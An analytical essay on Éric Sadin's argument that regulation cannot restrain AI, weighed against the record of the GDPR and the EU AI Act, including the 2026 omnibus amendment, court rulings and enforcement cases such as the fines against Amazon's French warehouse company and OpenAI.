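# Éric Sadin's scepticism about regulating AI, from the GDPR to the EU AI Act

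## Who is Éric Sadin, and which European laws are in question?

Éric Sadin is a French philosopher and essayist who has written ten books critical of digital technology since 2009. He thinks it is naive to trust regulation to hold artificial intelligence (AI) in check, and he puts his hope in organised refusal by workers and citizens instead. Regulation here means binding public rules on how anyone may make, sell or use AI, with penalties for breaking them. The European Union is the natural place to test his view because it has two far-reaching laws of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since May 2018. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

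### The books and their readers

Sadin began with surveillance and with software that predicts behaviour, in *Surveillance globale* (2009) and *La Société de l'anticipation* (2011). *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016) attacked Silicon Valley as an economic model and worldview that other countries were copying without much thought. *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018) sets out the thesis behind his later view of law, and *Faire sécession* (2021) turned to what people might do in response. His latest book, *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (October 2025), deals with the text and image generators that followed ChatGPT and includes a chapter titled "The great illusion of regulation".

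In France, Sadin is more a public figure than an academic one. CCCB Lab's short profile, *Éric Sadin*, lists *Le Monde*, *Libération* and *Die Zeit* among the papers he writes for. Introducing an interview with him, Libération (2025) said that some see him as a prophet of doom and others as an unusually clear-sighted whistle-blower. In the press sheet *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025), his publisher, L'échappée, reports sales above 15,000 copies for three of his titles and notes his standing in Latin America.

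The Buenos Aires publisher Caja Negra has published several of Sadin's books in Spanish, and Carmona (2020), who interviewed him for the Argentine newspaper *Clarín*, described an enthusiastic reception by critics and the public. Scholars in the region read him too. Andrada-Zurita (2023) reviewed his 2018 book for a Chilean journal under its Spanish title, *La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*. English-speaking academics have mostly ignored him. One of the few exceptions is Sutherland (2025), *Technocritique and its limits*, a sympathetic but critical study by a media scholar at the University of Southampton.

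The title of the 2018 book is borrowed from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul's *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), known in English as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" Ellul meant a logic more than the machines themselves. This logic, which spreads through a whole society, is to find the most efficient method for every activity and make people conform to it. Sadin (2026), in *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, the Argentine edition of his latest book, still quotes Ellul on this search for efficiency. Sutherland traces Sadin's basic framework to Ellul but notes differences between them. Ellul was also a Protestant theologian, and Sadin leaves the religion out. Ellul doubted that anyone knows what a human being essentially is, whereas Sadin's argument relies on faculties, above all judgement, that he considers natural and common to everyone.

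Sadin also differs from Ellul on who controls technique, which matters more for the question of law. For Ellul, technique develops by itself and nobody controls it. Sadin told Jardinet (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, that technique as a relatively autonomous field has disappeared and that only the "techno-economic" remains, in which engineers build what companies want. A statute could do little about technique that nobody controls, but if companies control it, a statute that binds them might work, so Sadin needs a separate argument for why it won't. He argues that lawmakers write laws that support the AI economy.

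### From information to command

Sadin says that people used digital systems to store, index and manipulate information until about 2010, when the systems also began to assess situations and report what is the case, often in real time and faster than any person could. He gave the navigation app Waze as an example in an interview with the Argentine newspaper *Página/12*, which IHU Unisinos (2020) republished in Portuguese. Waze works out the best route, a choice that a paper map leaves to the driver. Sadin calls this power "alethic", from the Greek *alētheia*, truth in the sense of unveiling.

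Sadin argues that truth always carries a command. Religious truth comes with dogmas that believers are expected to obey, and a system whose analysis far exceeds a person's own has a similar hold over them. In Sutherland's translation of the 2018 book, the results of such analyses have "a truth value insofar as corresponding actions must then be initiated". Sadin described to Jardinet an "injunctive turn of technology", in which people will give fewer instructions to machines than they receive from them.

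He sorts these instructions by how much pressure they put on people. At the inciting level, a system gives advice the user can ignore, as when a sports-coaching app proposes today's exercise or a connected mirror examines a face and recommends a cream. At the imperative level, software makes decisions about people, such as which of the four or five job applicants it interviewed are best, or whether a bank grants a loan. At the coercive level, people have little room to refuse. Sadin's example in the *Página/12* interview is the Amazon employee who takes orders from signals rather than from a manager, while sensors measure the work and the system prescribes the next movement. He thinks this level deserves far more study and protest than it gets.

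"Command" fits some of these cases better than others. The warehouse signal is literally an order. A credit score is not an order to the applicant; it goes to the bank, and the applicant only gets a yes or a no. But in each case, someone who used to weigh the decision, whether a shopper, a loan officer or a foreman, no longer does. That is probably a better way to state the thesis, and it is the loss Sadin minds most.

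His historical claim is weaker. He told *Página/12* that systems with the power to command are new in the history of technology. But assembly lines dictated workers' movements long before computers, and in his latest book Sadin himself describes the workers of the Industrial Revolution as cogs in mechanisms that surpassed them. He presents digital "innovation" there as the continuation of a dispossession two centuries old. Sutherland complains that Sadin uses phrases like "never before in history" so often in his books that it becomes hard to tell what is distinctive about the present. Sutherland also finds him oddly ready to believe what technology entrepreneurs say about their own products, which matters because Sadin's thesis is about how much authority those products have. Sadin's statement that nobody today believes humans decide who gets credit is also an impression.

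### Technoliberalism and antihumanism

When Sadin turns to politics, he often returns to his own term "technoliberalism", meaning an economic order that uses digital systems to turn every part of life into a market. In a 2017 interview with the Argentine newspaper *Río Negro*, republished by IHU Unisinos (2017), he defined it as a higher stage of capitalism that seeks to make money from all of life through complete knowledge of human behaviour, and he put Google near the front of it. This is supposed to work through the levels of command. A company that knows what someone is doing at each moment can suggest the most suitable purchase then, and a suggestion that people take for the truth about their needs sells better than an advertisement.

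In his latest book, Sadin puts more of the blame on the public. He writes that the industry succeeds because it relieves people of effort, which appeals to their natural laziness. The book opens with a fable about nightingales who gladly hand over their singing to automata. Sadin then regrets that neither political leaders nor ordinary people responded to ChatGPT by calling for an outright ban.

Sadin calls the way of thinking behind the business "antihumanism". It treats human judgement as a defect that systems should replace. In the *Río Negro* interview he paraphrased what he takes to be Silicon Valley's creed, that God left creation unfinished and the world is full of errors, which are us. Academic philosophers use the same word for doubt that there is any fixed human nature, but Sutherland stresses that this is not Sadin's main target. Sadin objects that hesitation, doubt and mistakes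 are part of free judgement, so a technology designed to remove them also removes the freedom.

This shapes what he would count as a successful law. He told Jardinet that worries about personal data are limited to privacy, and that even an AI free of all bias would still state truths for commercial ends. In *La inteligencia artificial o el desafío del siglo*, another review of the 2018 book, Díaz Rodríguez (2020) objects that Sadin scorns the new data-protection law without analysing its ethical and political foundations. Díaz Rodríguez also notes that Sadin calls in the book for legislation to prohibit the devices he condemns. So he objects to laws that set the terms on which AI may spread, rather than to outright prohibition.

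### The GDPR

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, a location trail or a purchase history. It binds companies and public bodies, including those outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it or monitor their behaviour there. The GDPR does not mention artificial intelligence, but it applies to the many AI systems that learn from personal data or use it to make decisions.

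An organisation that wants to use personal data needs one of six legal grounds. The best known is consent. Others include a contract with the person and a "legitimate interest" of the organisation that the person's rights do not outweigh. The organisation must also state its purpose and collect no more data than that purpose requires.

The people concerned have the right to obtain a copy of their data, have errors corrected, have the data deleted in certain cases, take it to another service, and object to some uses, including all direct marketing. They also have the right, with exceptions, not to face decisions that seriously affect them and are made by a machine alone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. National authorities, such as the CNIL in France, enforce these rules. For the most serious breaches, they can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual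 turnover, whichever is higher.

### The AI Act

Unlike the GDPR, which focuses on personal data, the AI Act treats AI systems as products. *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* (Ho-Dac, 2024), an early guide by a French law professor, places the Act in the tradition of European product-safety law: makers must show that a system conforms to the rules before they sell it, and authorities monitor the market afterwards. But the Act covers harm to fundamental rights as well as the usual product risks to health and safety.

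The AI Act imposes duties on "providers", who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and on "deployers", who use it in their work. The European Commission gives the example of a firm that builds a CV-screening tool and a bank that uses it. The Act exempts systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research done before a product's release.

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Parliament's briefing *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) describes bans on systems that pose unacceptable risks, conditions that high-risk systems must meet to enter the market, and duties to inform people when the risk comes from a lack of transparency. Late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT had reached the general public, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build into their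 own products.

| Part of the Act | What it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | For example social scoring, or reading employees' emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use such systems, apart from listed exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk systems | AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and uses in eight listed fields, among them employment, education and policing | Risk management, sound data, records, human oversight and a check of conformity before sale | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
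| Transparency duties | For example chatbots and deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content | 2 August 2026 in general |
| General-purpose models | Models able to do a wide range of tasks | Technical documentation and a summary of training content, with further safety duties for the most powerful | 2 August 2025 |

The first and last of these starting dates appear in Future of Privacy Forum's *The European Union's AI Act* (2025). The original text set August 2026 for most of the high-risk duties, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines. From 2 December 2026, the same amendment also bans systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse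 material, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes. Fines under the Act run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking a ban, with lower limits for other breaches.

Most of Sadin's harder examples fit this scheme. Recruitment software, credit scoring and systems that assign tasks to workers or monitor them all count in principle as high-risk, so on paper the Act will cover his imperative and coercive levels from December 2027. It largely leaves out the inciting level, because it bans manipulation only where it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A fitness app that gives sound advice and handles its users' data lawfully breaks neither law, even if it ends up making their decisions for them.

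## Why does Sadin think regulation cannot restrain AI?

Sadin makes two independent objections to regulation, though he does not always distinguish them. The first is that lawmakers write laws that help the AI economy grow. The second is that rules protecting privacy and personal data do nothing about the loss of judgement that worries him most.

### Laws written for the AI economy

His clearest statement about lawmakers is only a few sentences long. It comes from the interview with Carmona, which *Clarín*'s cultural supplement, *Revista Ñ*, published on 13 July 2020. Carmona asked whether the state, technology companies and algorithms should have the same status before the law. Sadin did not really answer. He spoke instead of our "lamentable naivety" about regulation, which people constantly invoke as if it could be a counterweight to technology. (The English wording comes by way of a Portuguese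 translation, so a particular word may not be his own.)

Sadin argues that regulation cannot restrain AI because the legislators who would have to write it are helping the industry. He says liberal democracies now live, and will go on living, under an "ordoliberalism" in which legislators write laws to sustain the economy of data, platforms and AI. He also accuses politicians of "culpable submission" to the techno-economic world. In his view, people trust regulation because they wrongly assume that legislators are there to protect them from abuses.

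Ordoliberalism is a German school of economic thought that dates from the 1930s. Its members held that markets do not sustain themselves and that the state must build and guard the legal framework in which firms compete. Sadin uses the term as a criticism. He thinks that even if the state passes many laws on digital technology, they are the laws the industry needs. This differs from the more familiar complaint about deregulation, in which the state steps back and lets companies do as they like.

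He named no law in that interview. He cannot have meant the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed only in April 2021. The GDPR had applied for two years by the time of the interview, and he may well have had it in mind when he spoke of the data economy, but this is an inference. The only policy he mentioned was open data, the publication of public-sector data for others to reuse. He sees it as a way for governments to hand the organisation of public life to private firms.

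### Why politicians go along

Sadin explains politicians' "submission" partly by governments' own wish to use AI. He told Carmona that politicians hope to automate the dealings between citizens and the administration, as well as transport, education and justice, to save staff and money. He traces this ambition to the dream of a sound "administration of things" held by the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, the early theorist of industrial society. He returned to the theme in November 2026, when Fontevecchia (2026) interviewed him for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil* on subjects including President Javier Milei's project of an "agentic state" ("agentic" is the industry's word for AI that carries out tasks by itself). Sadin does not draw the conclusion himself, but a government that plans to buy such systems has an obvious reason to regulate their makers lightly.

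He also thinks politicians get bad advice. In an interview with Kukso (2020), published in *La Nación* on 1 August, he said that states as well as companies were putting everything they had into AI and treating it as a great national cause. In his view, self-appointed experts, most with interests of their own, persuade politicians that AI is the inevitable economic future and that they "must not miss the train of history".

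Sadin (2018) also pointed to speed, arguing in an article for *Página/12* that ever shorter product cycles leave people no time to understand what is happening. That rules out politics, which he understands as deciding things together after argument and deliberation. He dislikes the industry comparing its progress to a tsunami, because people make these machines and nothing about them is natural. In May 2022 he told Ríos (2022), also for *Perfil*, that in many sectors it was already too late to act.

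Most of this is close to what political scientists call regulatory capture, where those who are supposed to control an industry come to serve it. Capture does happen, and it is plausible here, but in these interviews Sadin offers no evidence that would let anyone check, such as lobbying figures or a draft law that politicians weakened under pressure. His point about speed also fits poorly with the rest of his argument, because legislators' slowness hardly matters if they willingly serve the industry. If slowness is the problem, giving legislators more time, or halting a product by law until they have examined it, might help.

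### Personal data, ethics and responsible AI

Sadin made his other objection in the 2018 article, published on 23 February, three months before the GDPR began to apply. He wrote that people who want to look vigilant about AI call on ethics, which has become a wild card that each of them plays as they please. This ethics usually rests on what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, or freedom from interference, and protects individuals only against possible abuses of power. Ethical debates about AI therefore turn into endless questions about personal data and private life. Sadin thinks they miss the essential problem, which is new ways of living and organising work that offend against people's autonomy of judgement.

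In Sadin's example of the Amazon employee, the company could handle the employee's data entirely properly and the employee would still go wherever the signal directs. Sadin proposed different principles in the article, namely that people should decide their own actions freely and that nobody should reduce them to merchandise or to bodies that respond to signals. He regards free judgement and action as a founding principle of law and politics, and told both Carmona and Kukso that replacing it with automated protocols was a "legal-political rupture". On this view, AI is more than another product for the law to regulate, because it weakens the free judgement and action that the law assumes people are capable of.

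He repeated the complaint to Ríos four years later, saying that people still worried about privacy but were wholly indifferent to the denial of their subjectivity. He also claimed, without giving figures, that states watched people much less than in 2012–2013, around the time of Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. He rejected "surveillance capitalism", the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's name for the business of the big platforms. He said companies do not care about spying as such, but want to enter people's behaviour to manage their well-being, usually with their consent. If so, a law that relies on consent will not stop them. This point about the GDPR is again an inference, since Sadin did not mention the law.

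Sadin used to give privacy more weight. Sutherland notes that *La Vie algorithmique* (2015) lists it, with individual freedom and the prevention of harm, among the fundamental values that ethics must protect. The fairest reading seems to be that he thinks privacy is not enough. Even so, he does not address the part of the GDPR closest to his own concern, the right not to face certain decisions made by a machine alone. Its inclusion suggests that legislators cared about more than privacy.

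His remarks on ethics apply quite easily to responsible AI, the voluntary principles and charters in which companies promise to behave well, although the 2018 article does not discuss charters or ethics committees. "Wild card" is a reasonable description of a charter, because the company that writes it also decides what its words mean, but it fits a statute much less well. A company can reinterpret its own promise of fairness without penalty, whereas under the GDPR the authorities and the courts interpret the law, and a company that gets it wrong faces a fine. Sadin tends to treat charters and statutes as the same kind of false comfort.

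Sadin has said very little about the European laws by name. He mentions neither the GDPR nor the AI Act in the 2018 article, in his 2020 interviews with *Clarín*, *La Nación* and *Página/12*, in the 2022 interview with Ríos, or in his October 2025 conversation with *Libération*. The introduction to that conversation refers to the means that remain for regulating AI, but the newspaper's journalists wrote it. The closest thing to a verdict on the GDPR comes second-hand from Díaz Rodríguez, who found scorn for it in Sadin's 2018 book.

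Even so, Sadin probably means his general charge to cover the AI Act. The book with a chapter called "The great illusion of regulation" came out more than a year after the Act entered into force, and nothing in his later interviews suggests that he exempts it. But this is an inference about his attitude, not evidence that he has analysed the Act's bans or its duties for high-risk systems. He may also have named these laws somewhere in his many newspaper pieces. *Penser à temps* (Sadin, 2025) collects a whole volume of his op-eds and interviews from 2013 to 2025.

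### A coalition that includes the users

In the *Libération* interview, Sadin also dismissed the fashionable word "techno-fascism". He said fascism is a century old and involves authoritarian rule and a single imposed order. He sees today's situation as a coalition of interests between four groups. Technology firms develop AI systems for profit. Politicians support them because they imagine that digital innovation is the bright future of capitalism. Companies and public institutions use them to cut costs. Billions of individuals find that the systems make life easier and keep them constantly entertained. Sadin said people should study this combination instead of pointing childishly at the "big bad wolves" of tech.

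In the 2018 book he had described something more like a plot. Sutherland quotes a passage about an "implacable alliance" of industry, political leaders, much of the academic and scientific world and interest groups, all working to destroy the principles on which "we" are founded. Sutherland objects that this implies a unity of purpose that never existed, because technology companies compete with one another, often cynically, and much of what has happened was accidental.

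The 2025 version mostly escapes this objection, because a coalition of interests needs no common plan. A hospital manager who wants to save on staff and a teenager who wants an essay written have different aims, but both keep up the demand for AI. This version also better explains why laws might be weak. A legislator who wanted to restrict chatbots would annoy the companies that sell them, the offices that rely on them and many voters, so the bill could fail without anyone being corrupt. Sadin does not make this connection in the interview, but it is probably the best argument available to him, and it is better than "culpable submission".

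Sadin now sees the public as part of the problem. He was already moving towards this view in 2022, when he told Ríos that denouncing only the digital giants excuses everyone else from their share of the responsibility. In November 2026, during a visit to Buenos Aires, he berated adults who "abandon" their children to generative AI, as Fernández Irusta (2026) reported in *La Nación*. A few days later, *Perfil* used as its headline his remark that nobody can be an anti-capitalist, or refuse to fly, and then use ChatGPT or Claude. In the same interview, he told Fontevecchia that people should have met ChatGPT with *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for prudent judgement, but everyone had rushed to use the machines instead.

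### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if Sadin is right that legislators write these laws to support a market, the laws could still restrain the firms in it. Food hygiene rules help the restaurant trade because they make customers willing to eat in places they do not know, but inspectors also use them to close dirty kitchens. Sadin means the link to ordoliberalism as a criticism, but the ordoliberals wanted strong rules, including rules against monopolies. The legal scholar Labbé Figueroa (2024), in *Ordoliberalismo y subsidiariedad como principios para regular la inteligencia artificial*, recommends their doctrine as a basis for regulating AI.

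The GDPR shows how one law can have both purposes. Falque-Pierrotin (2018), in *L'utilisateur, acteur de la régulation des données*, described a crisis of trust in digital technology before the GDPR, in which people felt like objects inside a complicated information system. Sadin's own complaint is similar. Falque-Pierrotin headed the French data-protection authority, which enforces the GDPR, so she had good reason to speak well of it. But a law that restores trust by giving people rights benefits both them and the digital economy.

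An essay in the French journal Revue politique argues that social networks would not exist without the American Decency Act of 1996 and the European directive on electronic commerce. Lawmakers did help to create that industry, and this fact suits Sadin, but the essay treats it as a reason to value regulation. It calls regulation our collective will put into action, and argues that giving it up would mean giving up on making private companies serve the general interest. If legislation made the platforms possible, other laws could presumably have changed how they developed.

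Sadin's conclusion also requires the premise that legislators choose the industry's growth whenever it conflicts with protecting people. That may be true, but testing it requires looking at particular laws. His "from now on" is even harder to defend, because it predicts what every future parliament will do from what present ones do.

He might reply that such conflicts are irrelevant, since even an honest and well-enforced law would only produce fairer recruitment software, and the software would still be choosing candidates. This position is stronger, but it is no longer an argument about lawmakers, who could in principle ban the software altogether, as Sadin has at times wanted. Only a legislature can enact a general ban, though, and his account of legislatures gives him no reason to expect one. He could answer that lawmakers will act once enough people force them to. It would then be naive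 only to trust regulation while doing nothing else, and many people who favour regulation would agree.

The coalition of four is a problem for his hopes as well as theirs. He wants citizens and workers to refuse systems that offend their dignity, yet he counts billions of users among those with an interest in keeping AI. If users value convenience too much ever to vote for strict laws, it is hard to see why they would give up the products voluntarily. If they can change their minds, they can also elect different politicians. Some laws might even help them organise. The sociologist Casilli argued in a May 2018 newspaper interview that the GDPR made it possible to defend personal data collectively. Sutherland observes that almost all the acts of refusal Sadin recommends lie outside representative politics, which leaves lawmaking to the people he distrusts.

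In Sadin's defence, someone who enjoys a chatbot at home may still resent the software that sets the pace at work. This is presumably why he looks for testimony in workplaces, schools and hospitals, where people often have no say over the systems they use. Refusal also does not need a parliamentary majority, as a law does. The staff of one school can turn down a system even if the rest of the country goes on using it.

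But refusal protects particular places and leaves the industry as a whole much as it was. Sadin seems to partly accept this. In *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur* (A contretemps, January 2026), a sympathetic review of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, Sébastien Navarro quotes Sadin's view that once people abandon some of their faculties there is no way back, "except at the periphery", through the fierce will of individuals and groups. Navarro also quotes him as saying that we have accepted a total defeat by tech, and suspects that Sadin no longer quite believes in the demands that end the book.

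## Does the record of European law bear him out?

Sadin's charge concerns what lawmakers want, and the stated aims of the two laws fit that charge fairly well. The GDPR's full title pairs the protection of individuals with the "free movement" of their data. Article 1 bars member states from restricting that movement within the EU on data-protection grounds. Once every country applies the same level of protection, none can cite privacy as a reason to keep data at home.

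The first aim listed in Article 1 of the AI Act is to make the EU's internal market work better. The others are to spread the use of AI that people can trust, to encourage innovation, and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights to a high standard. The European Union restated these aims when it amended the Act in July 2026. Sadin would be unlikely to welcome a law intended to increase the use of AI.

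Some of this wording, though, results from the EU's limited powers. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow, and they give it no general power to protect people from technology. They do let it harmonise national rules for the internal market, and lawmakers relied mainly on that power for the AI Act. Lawmakers also used it in 2003 to ban tobacco advertising in newspapers and on the radio, against the tobacco companies' interests. So the aims show that lawmakers want a European market in AI, but not what lawmakers do when protecting people would harm that market.

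### Companies as their own inspectors

Both laws leave much of the daily work of compliance to companies. Under the GDPR, a company first decides for itself whether its "legitimate interest" outweighs the rights of the people whose data it uses, and it carries out its own impact assessment when the risks are high. Under the AI Act, the makers of most systems listed as high-risk, including hiring software, check their own products before sale. Only some biometric systems on that list need an outside examiner. In some cases, a maker can conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk, as long as it documents its reasoning and registers the system in an EU database.

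Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

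Self-assessment does not prove that lawmakers are colluding with industry. Many people fill in their own tax returns, and this works tolerably well because inspectors check some of them. But self-assessment depends heavily on the inspectors, and on the duties applying in the first place.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend both laws through a package called the digital omnibus. By December 2026 only the part on the AI Act had become law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval at the end of June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July.

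The amendment postponed the high-risk duties for hiring and the other listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. This also gave companies 16 more months to qualify for the original Act's exemption for older systems. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a hiring tool before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) Lawmakers also softened companies' duty to ensure, as far as they could, that employees who work with AI understood it well enough. Companies now need only take measures to support such understanding.

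Lawmakers blamed the delay on late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities, both of which were real problems. But the European Union also cited the risk of much higher costs, and it could have kept the original date and issued simpler guidance in the meantime. Lawmakers chose to wait when protecting people on time would have cost companies money, which is probably the best evidence in the record for Sadin's charge.

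Other parts of the amendment do not fit his charge well. Lawmakers used it to add the bans on systems that produce sexual abuse imagery and to spell out the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor. The Office can inspect the premises of companies it supervises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover. Legal scholars who want lighter rules were also dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Act overregulates and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

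The GDPR part was still a proposal in December 2026. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has agreed its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should do so in February. The Council wants to let companies train AI on personal data under the "legitimate interest" ground, with a right for people to object. The privacy campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026).

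The governments also rejected the one idea in the package that civil-society groups had liked. The Commission had proposed letting people accept or refuse tracking once, in their browser, and requiring websites to respect the choice. Countries including Germany and France warned of damage to the European economy, Rudl reports, and the Council dropped the plan. This is roughly how Sadin says legislators behave. But the same governments refused to narrow the definition of personal data, White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, although the Commission had wanted to and AI companies stood to gain. European lawmakers evidently disagree about how far to help the industry, which Sadin's account hardly allows for.

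### Bans, a court ruling and fines

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some products outright. Nobody may build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, or predict that a person will commit a crime from a personality profile alone. The Act also bans reading emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment. A company therefore cannot sell software that rates a candidate's enthusiasm from their face during a job interview, even if it documents the product thoroughly. But the bans cover a fairly small and notorious set of uses, and few large AI companies had built their business on them. Police may also still use live facial recognition in public places in some circumstances.

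In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, which calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. An applicant whom a bank had refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency and the bank could each refer the applicant to the other, and the applicant would get no explanation from either. In applying the GDPR, a law Sadin distrusts, the Court came close to his own view of how a score can come to determine a decision.

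Enforcement has gone less smoothly. In December 2023 the CNIL, the French authority, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, a decision Amazon contested. Hand-held scanners recorded when workers scanned items suspiciously fast and when they paused, sometimes for as little as a minute, and the company kept the figures for 31 days. The CNIL found this excessive and so penalised conduct that Sadin describes in his warehouse example, but it accepted that Amazon could use scanners to run the warehouse. In November 2024 Italy's authority, the Garante, fined the food-delivery company Foodinho €5 million, partly because couriers could not get a person to review its software's decisions about them.

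On 30 March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data breach, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. Within about a week the company had offered concrete measures and asked the authority to lift the order, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The service returned at the end of April. Sadin regrets that nobody responded to ChatGPT by calling for an outright ban, but Italy had something very like one for about a month, with the GDPR as its legal basis.

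In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Among other things, it found that OpenAI had not shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data and had no system for checking users' ages. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on OpenAI's appeal because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company generally answers on cross-border matters to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU base. In February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were under way, the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base, so the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland.

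The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, which cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, so the annulment doesn't establish that ChatGPT was lawful. The result is still embarrassing, because Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe. The rule that led to the annulment spares companies from dealing with each national authority separately. This makes trade within the single market easier, but here it also let OpenAI change regulators mid-case.

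### An applicant and a hiring program

Recruitment software is one of Sadin's examples. A company might receive 900 applications for a call-centre job, use a program to score the CVs, and have a recruiter invite the top 40 for interview.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the company may not, in principle, let software alone reject the other 860. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. Consent is doubtful when someone needs the job. Necessity is more promising, because the European data-protection authorities accept in their guidance that a company with tens of thousands of applicants may need an automatic first sift, but this is harder to argue with 900. Even if an exception applies, a rejected applicant can give their side, contest the decision and ask for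 a person to review it.

The company can avoid Article 22 more easily by having a recruiter actually weigh the applications and decide. If the recruiter just accepts the 40 highest-scoring applicants, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the score itself counts as the decision, although the Court was ruling on credit and judges might not treat hiring the same way. Applicants will rarely know how long the recruiter spent on their CVs.

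Any applicant can obtain a copy of their data. Where Article 22 applies, they can also require the company to explain how the program reached its result. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the explanation must set out the procedure and principles actually applied, in terms the person can understand. The case concerned an Austrian whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. A company that says an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show them to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

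The GDPR part of the omnibus could weaken these rights. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Commission wants to replace the right in Article 22 with a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then rely on necessity for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision. The EU's data-protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), objected and asked for such decisions to remain banned in principle. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found that an early Council draft had apparently dropped the change. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a later draft restated the right and denied employers a new exemption from the duty to tell people how their data is used. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text, and the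 outcome matters to workers. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their employment rights, and Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports a trade-union study that found the proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

The AI Act adds duties from December 2027. The maker of the program must examine its data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that a person can override it. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign a competent person to oversee it. The maker must enable that person to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. So lawmakers did see the danger that concerns Sadin most. A rejected applicant will also be able to ask the employer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.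 Unlike Article 22, this right applies even when a recruiter made the final choice. None of this applies to a program that dates from before the deadline and has not been changed since.

The record bears Sadin out in one respect, because neither law addresses whether employers should use software to judge people at all. The maker has to show that the program is accurate enough and that people can supervise it, but nobody has to show that scoring people is an acceptable way to choose among them. Applicants have no general right to have a person read their application from the start. A recruiter with 900 CVs to review in one afternoon will seldom overrule the software's ranking, even if the manual includes a warning about automation bias.

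### Defenders and legal scholars

The Jacques Delors Institute, a pro-European think tank in Paris, sees the AI Act as a democratic attempt to regain control of the technology. This seems partly right. Before the Act, companies could largely decide whether to sell software that read the emotions of job candidates. Elected lawmakers have now made that decision. They can also amend the Act, as they did in 2026 to ban "nudification" apps, though they also used this power to postpone the duties for high-risk systems.

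Legal scholars have criticised the GDPR for a different reason, that it relies too heavily on individual rights. The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove, in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023), argues that such rights leave too much work to individuals, who cannot monitor the many organisations that hold their data. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive explanations they have neither the time nor the expertise to use. In the hiring example, each of the 860 rejected applicants would have to write to the company, wait up to a month, make sense of the reply and perhaps complain to an authority. Most would apply for another job instead, and the company would keep using its program.

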